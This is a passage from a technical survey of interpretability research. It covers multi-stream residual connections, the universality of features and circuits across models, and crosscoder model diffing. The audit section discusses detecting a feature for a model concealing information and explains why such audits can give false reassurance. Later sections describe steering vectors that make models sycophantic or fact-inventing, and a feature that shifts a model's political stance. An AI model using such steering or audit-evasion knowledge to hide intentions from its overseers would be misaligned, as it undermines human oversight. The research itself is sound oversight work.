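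The gain was larger for transcoders, at 43.2 per cent, compared with 34.7 per cent for the ranked version and 11.8 per cent for the shuffled one. The shuffled version was unlikely to do well because its dictionaries had no information about which expert they were supposed to predict.

Part of the advantage comes from geometry. Each expert has 704 neurons and writes to a stream of 2,816 dimensions, so its outputs span at most a quarter of its dimensions, and knowing which expert produced an output narrows down where to look. The method is a promising way to improve reconstruction, but Bistras and Johnson tested it on one layer after a short training run. They haven't checked whether people can interpret the features or whether the model still works when the dictionaries replace its experts, so the method's value for explanation is still unknown.

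### Several residual streams

Nearly every method in this account assumes that each position has one residual stream. Hyper-connections replace it with several, usually four. DeepSeek-V4 uses a version that Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, developed at the company. If $X_l$ is a table with one row for each stream, a layer computes

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l).$$

The row $A_l$ blends the streams into one input vector for $F_l$, which is an ordinary attention or feed-forward step. The column $C_l$ sets how much of the output goes to each stream, while the square matrix $B_l$ mixes the existing streams. The model computes $A_l$, $B_l$ and $C_l$ from its current state, so they differ between tokens.

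Xie and colleagues require the entries of $B_l$ to be non-negative and each row and column to sum to 1. Without this rule, the mixing matrices of a 27-billion-parameter model amplified signals by a factor of up to 3,000 when multiplied across layers, and training became unstable. The rule also helps interpretability.

Write $\mathbf{1}^\top$ for a row of ones, so that $s_l = \mathbf{1}^\top X_l$ is the sum of the streams. Because the columns of $B_l$ sum to 1, $\mathbf{1}^\top B_l = \mathbf{1}^\top$. Therefore

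$$s_{l+1} = \mathbf{1}^\top B_l X_l + \mathbf{1}^\top C_l F_l(A_l X_l) = s_l + c_l\,F_l(A_l X_l),$$

where $c_l$ is the sum of the entries of $C_l$. Mixing moves content between streams but leaves the total alone, and each layer adds its output multiplied by one number. The sum grows just as an ordinary residual stream does.

The layers, however, don't read the sum. Suppose one stream holds a vector $v$ and another holds $-v$. The two cancel in the sum, so a lens applied to it shows neither, but a layer that reads only the first stream still receives $v$. Two states with the same sum can therefore lead to different behaviour.

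#### How fast the streams blend

With two streams and

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1\\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix},$$

each step passes a tenth of each stream to the other. The difference between the streams shrinks by a factor of 0.8 per step, so a vector written to one stream has a share of

$$\frac{1 + 0.8^k}{2}$$

left there after $k$ steps. That is 90 per cent after one step, 66 per cent after five and about 55 per cent after ten. The other 45 per cent is now in the second stream. A probe fitted to the first stream would find the same information with little more than half its original strength, even if no layer had touched it.

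Real mixing matrices vary greatly with depth. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures them in V4-Flash. Its figures imply that, in the first half of the network, an average of about 9 per cent of each stream passes to the others at each attention or feed-forward step. This is close to the toy example, though a few steps account for much of the average. In the second half, the average is a little under 2 per cent. This leakage still accumulates, and if it were even, only about half of a vector written at the start of the second half would be in its original stream by the end.

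#### Repairing attribution and lenses

Direct logit attribution needs only one extra calculation. Let the row $r$ hold the weights with which the model combines its streams before the unembedding. Applying the update rule repeatedly gives

$$r X_L = r B_{L-1}\cdots B_0 X_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\left(r B_{L-1}\cdots B_{l+1}C_l\right)F_l(A_l X_l).$$

The bracket is a single number, so each layer's output reaches the final vector changed only in size, and its share of a logit is calculated as before. If the model simply adds its streams, the bracket equals $c_l$. As with normalisation, this calculation holds the recorded matrices fixed, so a layer's share isn't the effect of deleting that layer.

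A researcher using the logit lens has to choose whether to decode the sum of the streams, a single stream, or the blend $A_l X_l$ that the next layer receives. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) applies the lens to each stream separately and also reports how the gap between correct and incorrect answers changes when one stream's connections are set to zero. The second test is necessary because a stream can contain a clear prediction that no later layer uses.

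Sparse dictionaries can cover all the streams at once. In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) trained crosscoders that share one list of features across streams and give each feature a separate output direction in each stream. In their small models, from layer 4 onwards, most features had their longest direction in the same stream. Layers also mostly read from and wrote to that stream. If large models behaved this way, researchers could study the dominant stream and largely ignore the rest.

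#### Ablation and rescue

Streams that look alike needn't be interchangeable. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, tested this on a model with 781 million parameters and four streams, which they trained themselves. At a given layer, they set two streams to zero and measured how far the model's predictions moved, using a standard distance between probability distributions called KL divergence. They then restored one of the two and calculated

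$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{KL with one stream restored}}{\text{KL with both at zero}}.$$

If zeroing both streams moved the predictions by 2.0 and restoring one reduced this to 0.4, the recovery would be 80 per cent. The other two streams stayed on throughout, and the mixing matrices stayed at the values recorded in a normal run. The measured recoveries, in per cent and averaged over layers, were:

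| Stream left at zero | Stream 0 restored | Stream 1 restored | Stream 2 restored | Stream 3 restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 58.7 | 74.8 | 66.5 |
| 1 | 84.4 | – | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| 2 | 80.6 | 58.5 | – | 71.5 |
| 3 | 71.1 | 66.6 | 72.8 | – |

Restoring any one stream undid more than half of the damage, so the streams carry much of the same information. Stream 1 was the least useful. Restoring it while stream 3 stayed at zero recovered 66.6 per cent, whereas restoring stream 3 while stream 1 stayed at zero recovered 82.4 per cent. Measuring the similarity between the streams' vectors didn't reveal this imbalance. A researcher who deletes a feature from one stream may see little effect even if the model relies on it, because other streams can supply it.

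The experiment tested only one small model, about the size of GPT-2 Large, and streams could easily take on different roles in a large one. The model passed the researchers' knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts, so they couldn't track correct answers and measured shifts in its predictions instead. Setting a stream to zero also puts the network in a state that never occurs in normal use.

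Scale or training does affect how a model uses its streams, as shown by V4-Flash, which is more than 360 times as large as the small models. Zhao and colleagues found that a typical step in V4-Flash uses the equivalent of about two of the four streams, and that the streams it uses most depend on depth. Streams 0 and 1 receive the most weight at 32 of the 44 reading steps in the first half of the model, and streams 2 and 3 at 36 of the 42 in the second. A lens or dictionary that followed one "dominant" stream, as results from the small models suggest, would miss much of the computation.

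When the researchers let each step read from or write to only its top three streams, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by at most 2.7 per cent. With only the top two, it rose by 12 to 14 per cent. Restricting writing to two streams cut the score on a set of grade-school maths problems from 96 to 58 per cent, but left the score on a broad knowledge test unchanged at 85. The weaker connections therefore contribute to the model's performance, which would not have been apparent from the knowledge test alone.

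Mixing matters mostly in the early layers. Switching it off in the second half of V4-Flash raised perplexity by 1.9 per cent, compared with 41 per cent in the first half. But replacing each early mixing matrix with its average over many texts raised perplexity by only 0.2 per cent. Researchers could therefore probably use one fixed matrix per step for all tokens, and applying the attribution formula would then take much less computation.

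Some developers have already dropped mixing to cut costs. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports that models with 15 billion parameters reached a loss of 1.660 without mixing, 1.659 with DeepSeek's constrained version, and 1.678 with a single stream. Without mixing, $B_l$ is the identity matrix, so nothing leaks between streams and each one follows the additive rule of an ordinary transformer. Tencent's Hy4 preview uses this form. A researcher still has several streams to inspect, but can at least tell which layers wrote to each one.

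### What inspection software has to handle

Researchers usually record and edit activations with hooks, small functions that run when the model reaches a given point in its code. Two common libraries for this are TransformerLens and nnsight. TransformerLens was built around its own versions of popular models, which used the same names for the same parts so that one script could run on many model families. This makes comparison easier, but each new design takes more work to support. The nnsight library wraps the developer's code and keeps the original names. It supports new models sooner, but researchers have to find out for themselves what each part does.

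Either way, someone has to describe the new architecture to the software. Shared names aren't enough, since a hook called "residual stream" could return one vector in Gemma and four in V4-Flash.

| Part of the model | What the software needs | Likely error without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokeniser | The characters each token covers, and the markers that the chat format adds | Comparing vectors that have different text behind them |
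| Compressed attention | The tokens behind each entry, the entries selected and the layer that built them | Crediting one token with the effect of a passage |
| Linear attention | Keys, values and fading factors at every token | Finding no record of where information came from |
| Experts | The experts chosen, their weights and the output of any shared expert | Treating a neuron that never ran as one that stayed quiet |
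| Hyper-connections | All streams, and $A$, $B$ and $C$ at every step | Decoding one stream as if it were the whole state |
| Output step | How the model combines its streams and normalises the result | Shares that don't add up to the logit |

Zhao and colleagues used PyTorch and Hugging Face Transformers, two standard software libraries, to record V4-Flash at 86 places, one for each attention and feed-forward step in its 43 layers. This covered the streams, but the experts and compressed entries would need separate hooks.

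Fast code also makes models harder to inspect, because it often combines many operations into one program on the chip. The intermediate values then exist only briefly inside the chip, where a hook cannot copy them. DeepSeek combined most of the small operations in V4 this way. The design from Zhang, Qin and colleagues writes out its full set of streams only once every four steps. A researcher can rebuild the missing states from the recorded outputs, or run a slower version of the model that performs each operation separately.

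A slower version is useful only if it computes the same thing as the original. One check is to run it without edits and compare its logits with the original's. Another is to replace an activation with its own recorded value, which should change nothing. For attribution, the shares should add up to the logit gap the model produced. Mixture-of-experts models complicate these checks because a tiny rounding difference can change which experts the router picks when their scores are close. Low-precision weights make such differences larger. When two versions disagree on a few tokens, comparing which experts ran will often show whether the cause is rounding or a mistake in the code.

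## Whether different models learn the same features

A researcher can run the same tools on Gemma, Llama and Qwen but may find different things in each. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on similar tasks form similar features and connect them into similar circuits. (A circuit is a set of components, such as attention heads and neurons, that together perform a task.) In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) explain that if the hypothesis is largely true, researchers could build something like a periodic table of circuits and consult it for every new model. If it is false, detailed manual work on one model makes much less sense, because researchers would have to start again with the next.

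People use the word "universal" for at least four claims:

1. The same method works. A procedure developed on one model gives usable results on another.
2. The same features exist. Both models represent a given property, perhaps along different directions.
3. The same circuits compute with them. The models perform a task through the same steps, in corresponding components.
4. The same vectors can be reused. A probe, steering vector or feature dictionary from one model works in the other, directly or after a conversion.

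Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, where models share algorithms but may encode them differently, from strong universality, where their representations converge. They consider the weak version better supported.

The claim that the same methods work on different models is the easiest to establish. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for finding circuits, reports that one search algorithm with fixed settings ran on six small models from different families, on two tasks each, without tuning for any family. Each run took between 86 and 366 seconds. But a search can succeed on all six models and still find a different circuit in each.

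### Measuring similarity

The simplest measure compares single units. A researcher runs the same text through models A and B, records each unit's activation at every token, and finds the best match for unit $i$ of model A:

$$r_i = \max_j \, \mathrm{corr}(a_i, b_j).$$

Matching units across models by when they activate requires the models' tokens to line up. The best match among thousands of candidates will score fairly high by chance, so the result needs a baseline. A property that model A represents in one neuron and model B spreads over three will get a low score, although both models represent it. Because the measure depends only on when units activate, two neurons that both respond to years would match even if one promotes years in the output and the other suppresses them.

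Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares whole layers. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' activations, with one row per input and each column's mean subtracted. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 1 if one set of activations is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other, and the two layers can have different widths.

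CKA can be high even when two layers are unrelated. If both layers contain independent random noise with $d$ coordinates, the expected score on $n$ inputs is roughly $d/(n+d)$. With 4,096 coordinates, that is 0.84 for 800 inputs and 0.04 for 100,000. Real activations vary mostly along fewer than $d$ directions, so the expected score for unrelated layers is lower but still above zero.

A high CKA score on its own is no evidence that two models have learned the same features, because networks that have learned nothing can also score high. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 16 models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. Pairs of trained models had an average CKA of 0.612, while pairs of untrained models with random weights averaged 0.864.

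Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified a second source of inflation. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. For two 32-layer models, that is the highest of 1,024 scores, so deeper models look more alike. Their correction is to shuffle the rows of $Y$, which breaks the link between the two models' activations for the same input, and recompute the score many times. If $\tau$ is a threshold that shuffled data rarely exceeds, the calibrated score is

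$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}\right).$$

When the reported score is a maximum over layers, they take the same maximum in every shuffle.

They applied this to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that growing networks converge on a shared representation of the world, even when some process images and others text. The trend in CKA and similar scores largely disappeared, but a trend in shared neighbours remained. To measure it, one lists the $k$ inputs closest to each input in each model and counts how many appear on both lists. The fraction expected by chance is only $k/(n-1)$ for $n$ inputs, or 1 per cent for ten neighbours among 1,001 inputs. Distances to these neighbours did not converge. A text about Paris may therefore have a text about Lyon among its nearest neighbours in both models, without being equally close to it in both. *What Converges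 in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that neighbour counts and CKA differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between their results doesn't purely reflect a difference between local and global structure.

CKA also gives most weight to the directions along which activations vary most. The J-lens experiments on Claude showed that a part of the activation vector with little variance can have most of the influence on the output. Two models could differ completely in such a part and still get a high CKA score.

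Researchers can also train a sparse autoencoder on each model and match the features by correlation. This avoids depending on how each model divides its work among neurons, but it adds randomness from training the autoencoders. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of the features stay the same when researchers retrain an autoencoder on the same model with a different random seed. The comparison also misses any features that neither autoencoder captured.

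A researcher can also fit a matrix $W$ that maps model A's activations to model B's, so that $Wh_A \approx h_B$ on many texts, and then test it on new ones. This comes closest to a practical test, because a map that works could transfer probes and steering vectors between the models. But a full matrix between two 4,096-dimensional residual streams has 16.8 million entries and can easily overfit. A map that fits well on average can also lose rare features that contribute little variance, which may include the ones a safety researcher wants.

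### Changing only the random seed

The smallest change between two models is the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues compared five GPT-2 Small models trained from different seeds, and did the same with five GPT-2 Medium models. They ran 100 million tokens through the models and, for every neuron in one model, found the best-correlated neuron in each of the other four. As a baseline, they used a random matrix to mix each other model's neurons and found the best match among the mixtures. They called a neuron universal if its average correlation with its best matches exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5, a threshold they admit is arbitrary.

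In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, or about 1.3 per cent, qualified as universal. The share was similar in Pythia-160M, a small research model, and 4.2 per cent in GPT-2 Small. Most of the universal neurons had a clear function. Some responded to a particular letter, to the token after a comma or to medical text, and one lowered the probability of numbers that look like years. The universal neurons were usually inactive and occasionally very active, whereas the inputs to other neurons roughly followed a bell curve.

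This result is compatible with the late-2026 claim that most neurons have one main function, because a neuron can have a clear function in one model while the same work is divided differently in another. The count comes from older models without gated neurons, so the share could differ in current designs. Still, the result means that a list of labelled neurons is unlikely to apply to another model, even one with the same architecture and training data.

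Attention heads also vary between seeds. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers in 26 configurations, with 50 runs for most of them and five for those the size of GPT-2 Small. They matched each head with the most similar head in the same layer of another run, comparing attention weights on a fixed set of prompts. In one eight-layer model, average similarity fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again towards the output. The dip is more informative than the exact values because attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated heads would score above zero.

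The instability was worst for longer prompts, and in deeper layers the least stable heads tended to be more important. An account of how a model works could therefore depend heavily on heads with no close counterpart in another training run. The residual stream was much more stable than the heads. Weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, made the heads more stable, so developers have some control over how reproducible a model's internals are.

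### Features in related models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether features are arranged in similar ways in models of different sizes or generations. They compared Pythia-70m with Pythia-160m, Gemma 1 with Gemma 2, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Llama 3 with Llama 3.1. They paired each feature from one model's autoencoder with the most correlated feature from the other's. They then discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no shared word among their top five tokens, and pairs in which several features had the same partner. This usually left between 10 and 30 per cent of the pairs.

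Two scores were used to compare how these features are arranged in the two models. SVCCA measures how well the two sets of directions line up after a separate linear transformation of each. RSA measures whether features that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other.

| Gemma-2-2B, layer 11, and Gemma-2-9B, layer 21 | Matched features | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SVCCA | 0.70 | 0.009 |
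| RSA | 0.195 | 0.0004 |

Both scores are far above chance, but the stricter one is low in absolute terms. The two models arrange their matched features similarly after allowing for stretching and skewing, but the actual distances between features are much less alike. The two Llama models did worse than the two Gemma models. The 7 per cent of feature pairs that remained after filtering had an SVCCA score of 0.3, although that score came from a later layer, where scores were generally lower.

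Groups of features with related meanings often matched well. In Pythia, 24 features for emotions scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs. But in Gemma, 21 features for countries scored 0.39, compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Lan and colleagues kept only pairs of features that had some top words in common, so the scores describe how the matching features are arranged and don't measure what share of all features match. The study also covers only models with the same tokeniser, usually from the same developer, so it provides little evidence about whether Gemma and Llama learn the same features, and even less about Gemini and Claude.

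### A transformer and Mamba

If models learn similar features because they share the transformer's layout, a model with another layout should learn different ones. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared Pythia-160M with a 130-million-parameter Mamba model, which uses a fixed-size state instead of attention. Both models use the same tokeniser and were trained on the same text collection. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each layer of each model, then ran a million tokens through both models and found the best match in Mamba for every Pythia feature.

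They also measured how much of any mismatch comes from retraining alone:

| Pythia features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Features from Mamba | 0.74 |
| Features from Pythia trained with another seed | 0.76 |
| Features from another autoencoder on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture therefore reduced the match only slightly more than changing the seed did. The comparison slightly favours Mamba, because its 24 layers, against Pythia's 12, offered twice as many candidates for each match. More than 30 per cent of Pythia's features had a Mamba counterpart with a correlation above 0.95. Matching neurons instead of features showed almost no similarity. Matched features also tended to be at the same relative depth, so a feature from Pythia's layer 5 usually had its match around Mamba's layer 10.

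The best matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, suffix or punctuation mark. More complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and the two features in a pair responded to the same theme but most strongly to different examples. Averages like 0.74 therefore combine near-perfect agreement on simple features with much weaker agreement on complex ones.

Wang and colleagues then looked at the circuit that continues repeated patterns. When a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, a language model tends to predict B. Transformers do this with two attention heads. The first copies information about each token to the next position, so the vector at B records that A came before it. When A reappears, the second head finds this record and copies B. In Mamba, the researchers traced the same behaviour mainly to layer 17, where a short convolution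 over a few neighbouring tokens combines A and B and writes them into the layer's state one position after B.

Mamba uses the same algorithm, but the information enters its state one token later than someone used to transformers would expect. An experimenter who patched only the state input at B could easily conclude that the circuit was missing.

### The same task, different circuits

Even transformers with similar features can use different circuits. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, examined how models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compare numbers. Qwen models of different sizes used a highly consistent circuit, in which a few attention heads write the relevant signal. In other families, the information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components. All of these models can do the task, so comparing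 their answers alone would not have revealed the difference.

Models in one family usually share a tokeniser and much of their training data and recipe, any of which could explain why the Qwen models agree. Three Qwen models are therefore closer to one observation than to three as evidence of how language models in general compare numbers.

Smaller models show a similar contrast. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), numerical comparison in GPT-2 Small depends on two attention heads, while Pythia-160M uses five heads and part of its last two feed-forward layers. That part of the feed-forward layers also handles subject–verb agreement, so removing it to test numerical comparison would damage grammar too.

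Different models may have circuits for the same concepts but at different layers. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compares a Qwen and a DeepSeek code model on two programming languages. Both models had dedicated circuitry for the same concepts, but it was most concentrated around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 and 7 in DeepSeek, whichever language the code was in. A comparison of only two models can't establish a general rule, but it suggests that findings about which concepts have dedicated circuitry transfer between models better than findings about where that circuitry is.

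*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found different circuits in three models of about a billion parameters each. If circuits also differ between models with 70 billion parameters or more, a circuit found in a large Llama model would not transfer to Claude or GPT-4, and each model would need its own analysis. But this extrapolates far beyond the sizes tested. Larger models could converge more, as the Platonic hypothesis predicts, or they could have room for even more ways to do the same task.

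#### Different parts, same algorithm

Different models appear more alike when researchers describe circuits by what they compute instead of by which heads they use. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* reports that independently trained transformers have different weights but do the same essential computation in small subspaces. In one experiment, networks trained on simple random sequences each did this computation in three dimensions. The subspaces were nearly perpendicular between networks, but the computation inside them was the same. In GPT-2 models of several sizes, a single direction in each model controlled subject–verb agreement, and flipping it reversed singular and plural throughout the generated text.

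If two models represented the same features in perpendicular subspaces, those features would look unrelated to anyone comparing raw vectors. This is the weak universality that Barez and colleagues describe. It would help a researcher understand a new model but wouldn't give them a vector to copy into it. Even in small networks trained to combine elements of mathematical groups, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found mixed evidence for universality across groups and architectures, although the networks consistently learned one kind of algorithm (*A Toy Model of Universality*, 2023).

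#### Problems with comparing circuits

The amount of overlap between two circuits also depends on how researchers find them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits for different tasks within the same model. With one attribution method and the top 10 per cent of components, pairs of circuits shared 83 and 88 per cent of their components in two Gemma models, and 45 to 49 per cent in Llama and Qwen models. With a different attribution method, the overlap was 11 to 31 per cent across all the models. A high overlap between two circuits therefore isn't much evidence of a common mechanism, since circuits for different tasks can overlap by 88 per cent.

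Differences in prompts can also make models appear to differ. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that a circuit discovered on one variant of a task often fails on another variant in the same model. In some cases, neither variant's circuit could explain the model's behaviour on the other. If two research groups study different models with slightly different prompts, they could therefore report a difference between the models even though both models contain both mechanisms.

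### Reusing vectors

The residual stream has no preferred coordinates, so models from two training runs can represent the same features along different directions. A vector taken from one model is therefore close to meaningless in the other until it is converted to that model's coordinates.

*Features of SAEs are universal*, a LessWrong post by an independent researcher, illustrates this with nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different seeds. The researcher applied an autoencoder trained on one copy to the activations of the others. From the second block onwards, the reconstructions were worse than predicting the average activation. After the researcher fitted a rotation between each pair of models, the same autoencoder explained 85 to 99 per cent of the variance. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single-author experiment on very small models.

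The post also reports that random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations had a recovery score of 94 to 98 per cent. A high score therefore requires little more than matching the overall shape of the data, and it doesn't establish that the right features are active on the right texts. The two autoencoders' feature directions also had cosine similarities above 0.9 before any rotation. This is hard to reconcile with the post's explanation, because randomly rotated directions in 512 dimensions would almost never be that close. Those matches may have another cause, such as a common starting point for the autoencoders.

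Steering vectors from one copy also failed in the others, often pushing behaviour the wrong way. The author recommends rotating the vectors first, but only predicts that this would help. Models of different widths would need a more general map than a rotation, and fitting either kind of map requires activations from both models.

Usama and Chang trained a probe to predict whether one model would answer a question correctly, then applied it to another model. It was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probes relied on changed only 1.5 to 5.5 per cent of answers. The researchers conclude that models share information about correctness but hardly use it. The data don't fully support this conclusion, because a probe that does little better than guessing may have missed the directions the models do use.

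### From similar features to an audit

Suppose an auditor finds a feature in an open model that activates when the model is about to withhold information from a user. The auditor wants to use the feature to check a closed model, and cites a study in which features from the two kinds of model had an average correlation of 0.74.

Even a correlation of 0.74 leaves many errors. If a feature is either on or off, and is on at 1 per cent of tokens in both models, the closed model's version would be off at about 26 per cent of the tokens where the open model's version is on. With a correlation of 0.5, which is more typical of complex features, it would be off at about half of them. "About to withhold information" is a complex feature, so the error rate of about half is probably more relevant.

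The auditor also has to find the feature's counterpart in the closed model. Matching by correlation and fitting a linear map both require that model's activations, which only its developer can record. Even a perfect match in activation would not show that the feature affects both models' behaviour in the same way.

Negative results carry the greatest risk. An auditor who learned that a few attention heads in Qwen encode the signal for comparing numbers might look for such heads in a model from another family, find none, and wrongly conclude that the model does not compare numbers internally. Testing the model's answers would expose this mistake, but there may be no such test for concealed intentions, in which case the audit would give false reassurance.

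The auditor can take a method and a set of hypotheses from the open model. The developer of the closed model can repeat the whole procedure on that model, using the open model's results as a guide to which concepts to look for and which controls to run.

### When a finding generalises

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) starts from the problem that "the same circuit" has no fixed meaning. Components in different models can correspond in what they do, where they are, when they form during training, how they interact with other components, or which region of weight space they occupy. A finding can generalise in one of these respects but not another.

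Trott compared attention heads that attend to the previous token across nine seeds of each of four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. In every size, such heads began to appear after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Their location varied much more than their timing, especially between sizes. Another Pythia model would therefore probably develop a previous-token head at about the same point in training, but its layer is harder to predict. These results describe attention patterns, which Trott notes don't by themselves establish a head's function.

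Each of the four claims about universality needs its own evidence in the new model:

| Claim | Evidence in favour | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| The method works | It passes its usual controls in the new model, on text it wasn't fitted to | It runs but does no better than on an untrained network |
| The feature exists | A counterpart matches far better than chance, and nearly as well as between two seeds of one model | The best match is no better than for shuffled data |
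| The circuit is the same | Interventions chosen from the first model's circuit have the predicted effects, on several variants of the task | The task survives the removal of the supposed circuit, and backup components don't explain why |
| The vector can be reused | After conversion, it works almost as well on new text as a vector fitted to the new model | A random vector of the same size works equally well |

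A result that holds across seeds supports a claim about one architecture and training recipe. To extend it to language models in general, researchers need to test several model families, preferably including a model they set aside until they had written down their predictions. They also need to test larger models separately, because most of the studies above used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

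Outsiders can test only predictions about a closed model's output. If a circuit found in many open models causes a characteristic mistake, such as misjudging numbers with a certain pattern of digits, anyone can check whether Claude or GPT-6 Astra makes the same mistake. If one does, it is more likely to share the circuit, though a different circuit could cause the same mistake.

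## What training data leaves inside a model

Most of the comparisons so far were meant to find what two models have in common, but an auditor with a new model often wants a list of what it contains that a better-understood model lacks. Researchers call the search for such differences model diffing, after the "diff" tools that show programmers which lines of a file have changed. For two models with different designs, the main method is the crosscoder, which learns a single list of features for both. Researchers have used it to find a feature for Chinese government positions in one model and a feature for American superiority in another. A comparison of two finished models can't establish that these features came from the text each model was trained on.

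### How a crosscoder compares two models

A crosscoder learns from pairs of activations. The researcher runs the same text through models A and B and records a vector from one layer of each, at positions where both models have processed the same characters. The two vectors, $x^A$ and $x^B$, can have different lengths.

Each model has its own encoder matrix, $E^A$ or $E^B$, which turns its vector into one number per feature. The crosscoder averages the two sets of numbers and keeps only the largest:

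$$f = \mathrm{TopK}\!\left(\tfrac12\,(E^A x^A + E^B x^B)\right).$$

Two decoders then rebuild the original vectors from the same list $f$:

$$\hat x^A = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat x^B = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^B.$$

Training minimises the sum of the two squared errors, $\lVert x^A-\hat x^A\rVert^2 + \lVert x^B-\hat x^B\rVert^2$. Each feature has one activation but two directions, $d_i^A$ in model A's coordinates and $d_i^B$ in model B's. These directions needn't resemble each other, so the method also works for separately trained models.

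To see which model a feature belongs to, researchers compare the lengths of its two directions:

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^A\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert}.$$

A feature whose decoder vectors have length 0.9 for model A and 0.1 for model B has a relative decoder norm of 0.9, so it contributes almost entirely to model A. A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature.

This procedure favours shared features. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain why in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, using an earlier version that penalises active features instead of keeping a fixed number of them. Suppose a feature reduces the error in one model by 5 and adds a penalty of 2, for a net gain of 3. A feature that does the same in both models reduces the total error by 10 and adds a penalty of 4, for a net gain of 6. If the dictionary doesn't have room for both, training favours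 the shared feature. Keeping a fixed number of features has a similar effect, since a shared feature reduces the error in both models while taking up one place.

A feature found in only one model can still be included in the dictionary if it covers more text, which usually means combining unrelated things. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a small Claude model with its fine-tuned version, the exclusive features were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many had no clear meaning. The researchers reproduced this difference using artificial data with 700 true features and a dictionary of 1,024. The difference disappeared with 450 true features and a dictionary of 4,096, which supports their explanation that features compete for space in the dictionary.

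### Reserving features for each model

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) counter the pressure on features to become shared by dividing the dictionary in advance. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) has one set of features for model A, another for model B and a third for both. Features in A's set can't read from or write to model B, so errors in reconstructing B's activations don't push them to become shared.

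A test of the DFC used artificial activations built from 2,048 concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of the two simulated models. The DFC recovered more of these 102 than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. It also usually produced more false positives, either by placing a shared concept in an exclusive set or by learning a feature that matched no concept.

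Some false positives follow from the design. A researcher who reserves 6,554 places for each model will get up to 6,554 "exclusive" features for each, however much or little the models differ. The number of exclusive features depends on this setting, so it can't measure how different two models are.

### Llama and Qwen

Jiralerspong and Bricken first compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They trained the crosscoder on 100 million aligned pairs of activations from the middle layers, half from web pages and half from chatbot conversations. The dictionary had 131,072 features, with 5 per cent reserved for each model and an average of 200 active per pair. It explained 81.7 per cent of the variance in the activations, the same as a standard crosscoder.

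Before looking for differences, the researchers checked whether the shared features really matched between Llama and Qwen. They took directions in Llama, known as persona vectors, that make it evil, sycophantic or prone to inventing facts. For each vector, they found the ten shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to it and averaged the corresponding Qwen directions, weighted by similarity. Adding this average to Qwen's activations produced similar behaviour. With the fact-inventing vector, for example, both models made up Nobel Prize winners. No single feature had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with any of the three vectors, so translating them to Qwen required combining several features. The evidence consists mainly of sample replies, but this is a stronger test than reconstruction error because the persona vectors came from outside the crosscoder.

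#### Chinese Communist Party alignment

The researchers call one of Qwen's exclusive features Chinese Communist Party (CCP) alignment. Qwen normally declines to answer questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. When the researchers subtracted the feature, Qwen described the protests and the use of the army against them, and when they added it, Qwen defended the government's actions. Across 30 questions on sensitive topics, a judge model rated Qwen's answers as more favourable to the Chinese government when the researchers strengthened the feature and less favourable when they weakened it. The answers stayed coherent across the range of strengths tested.

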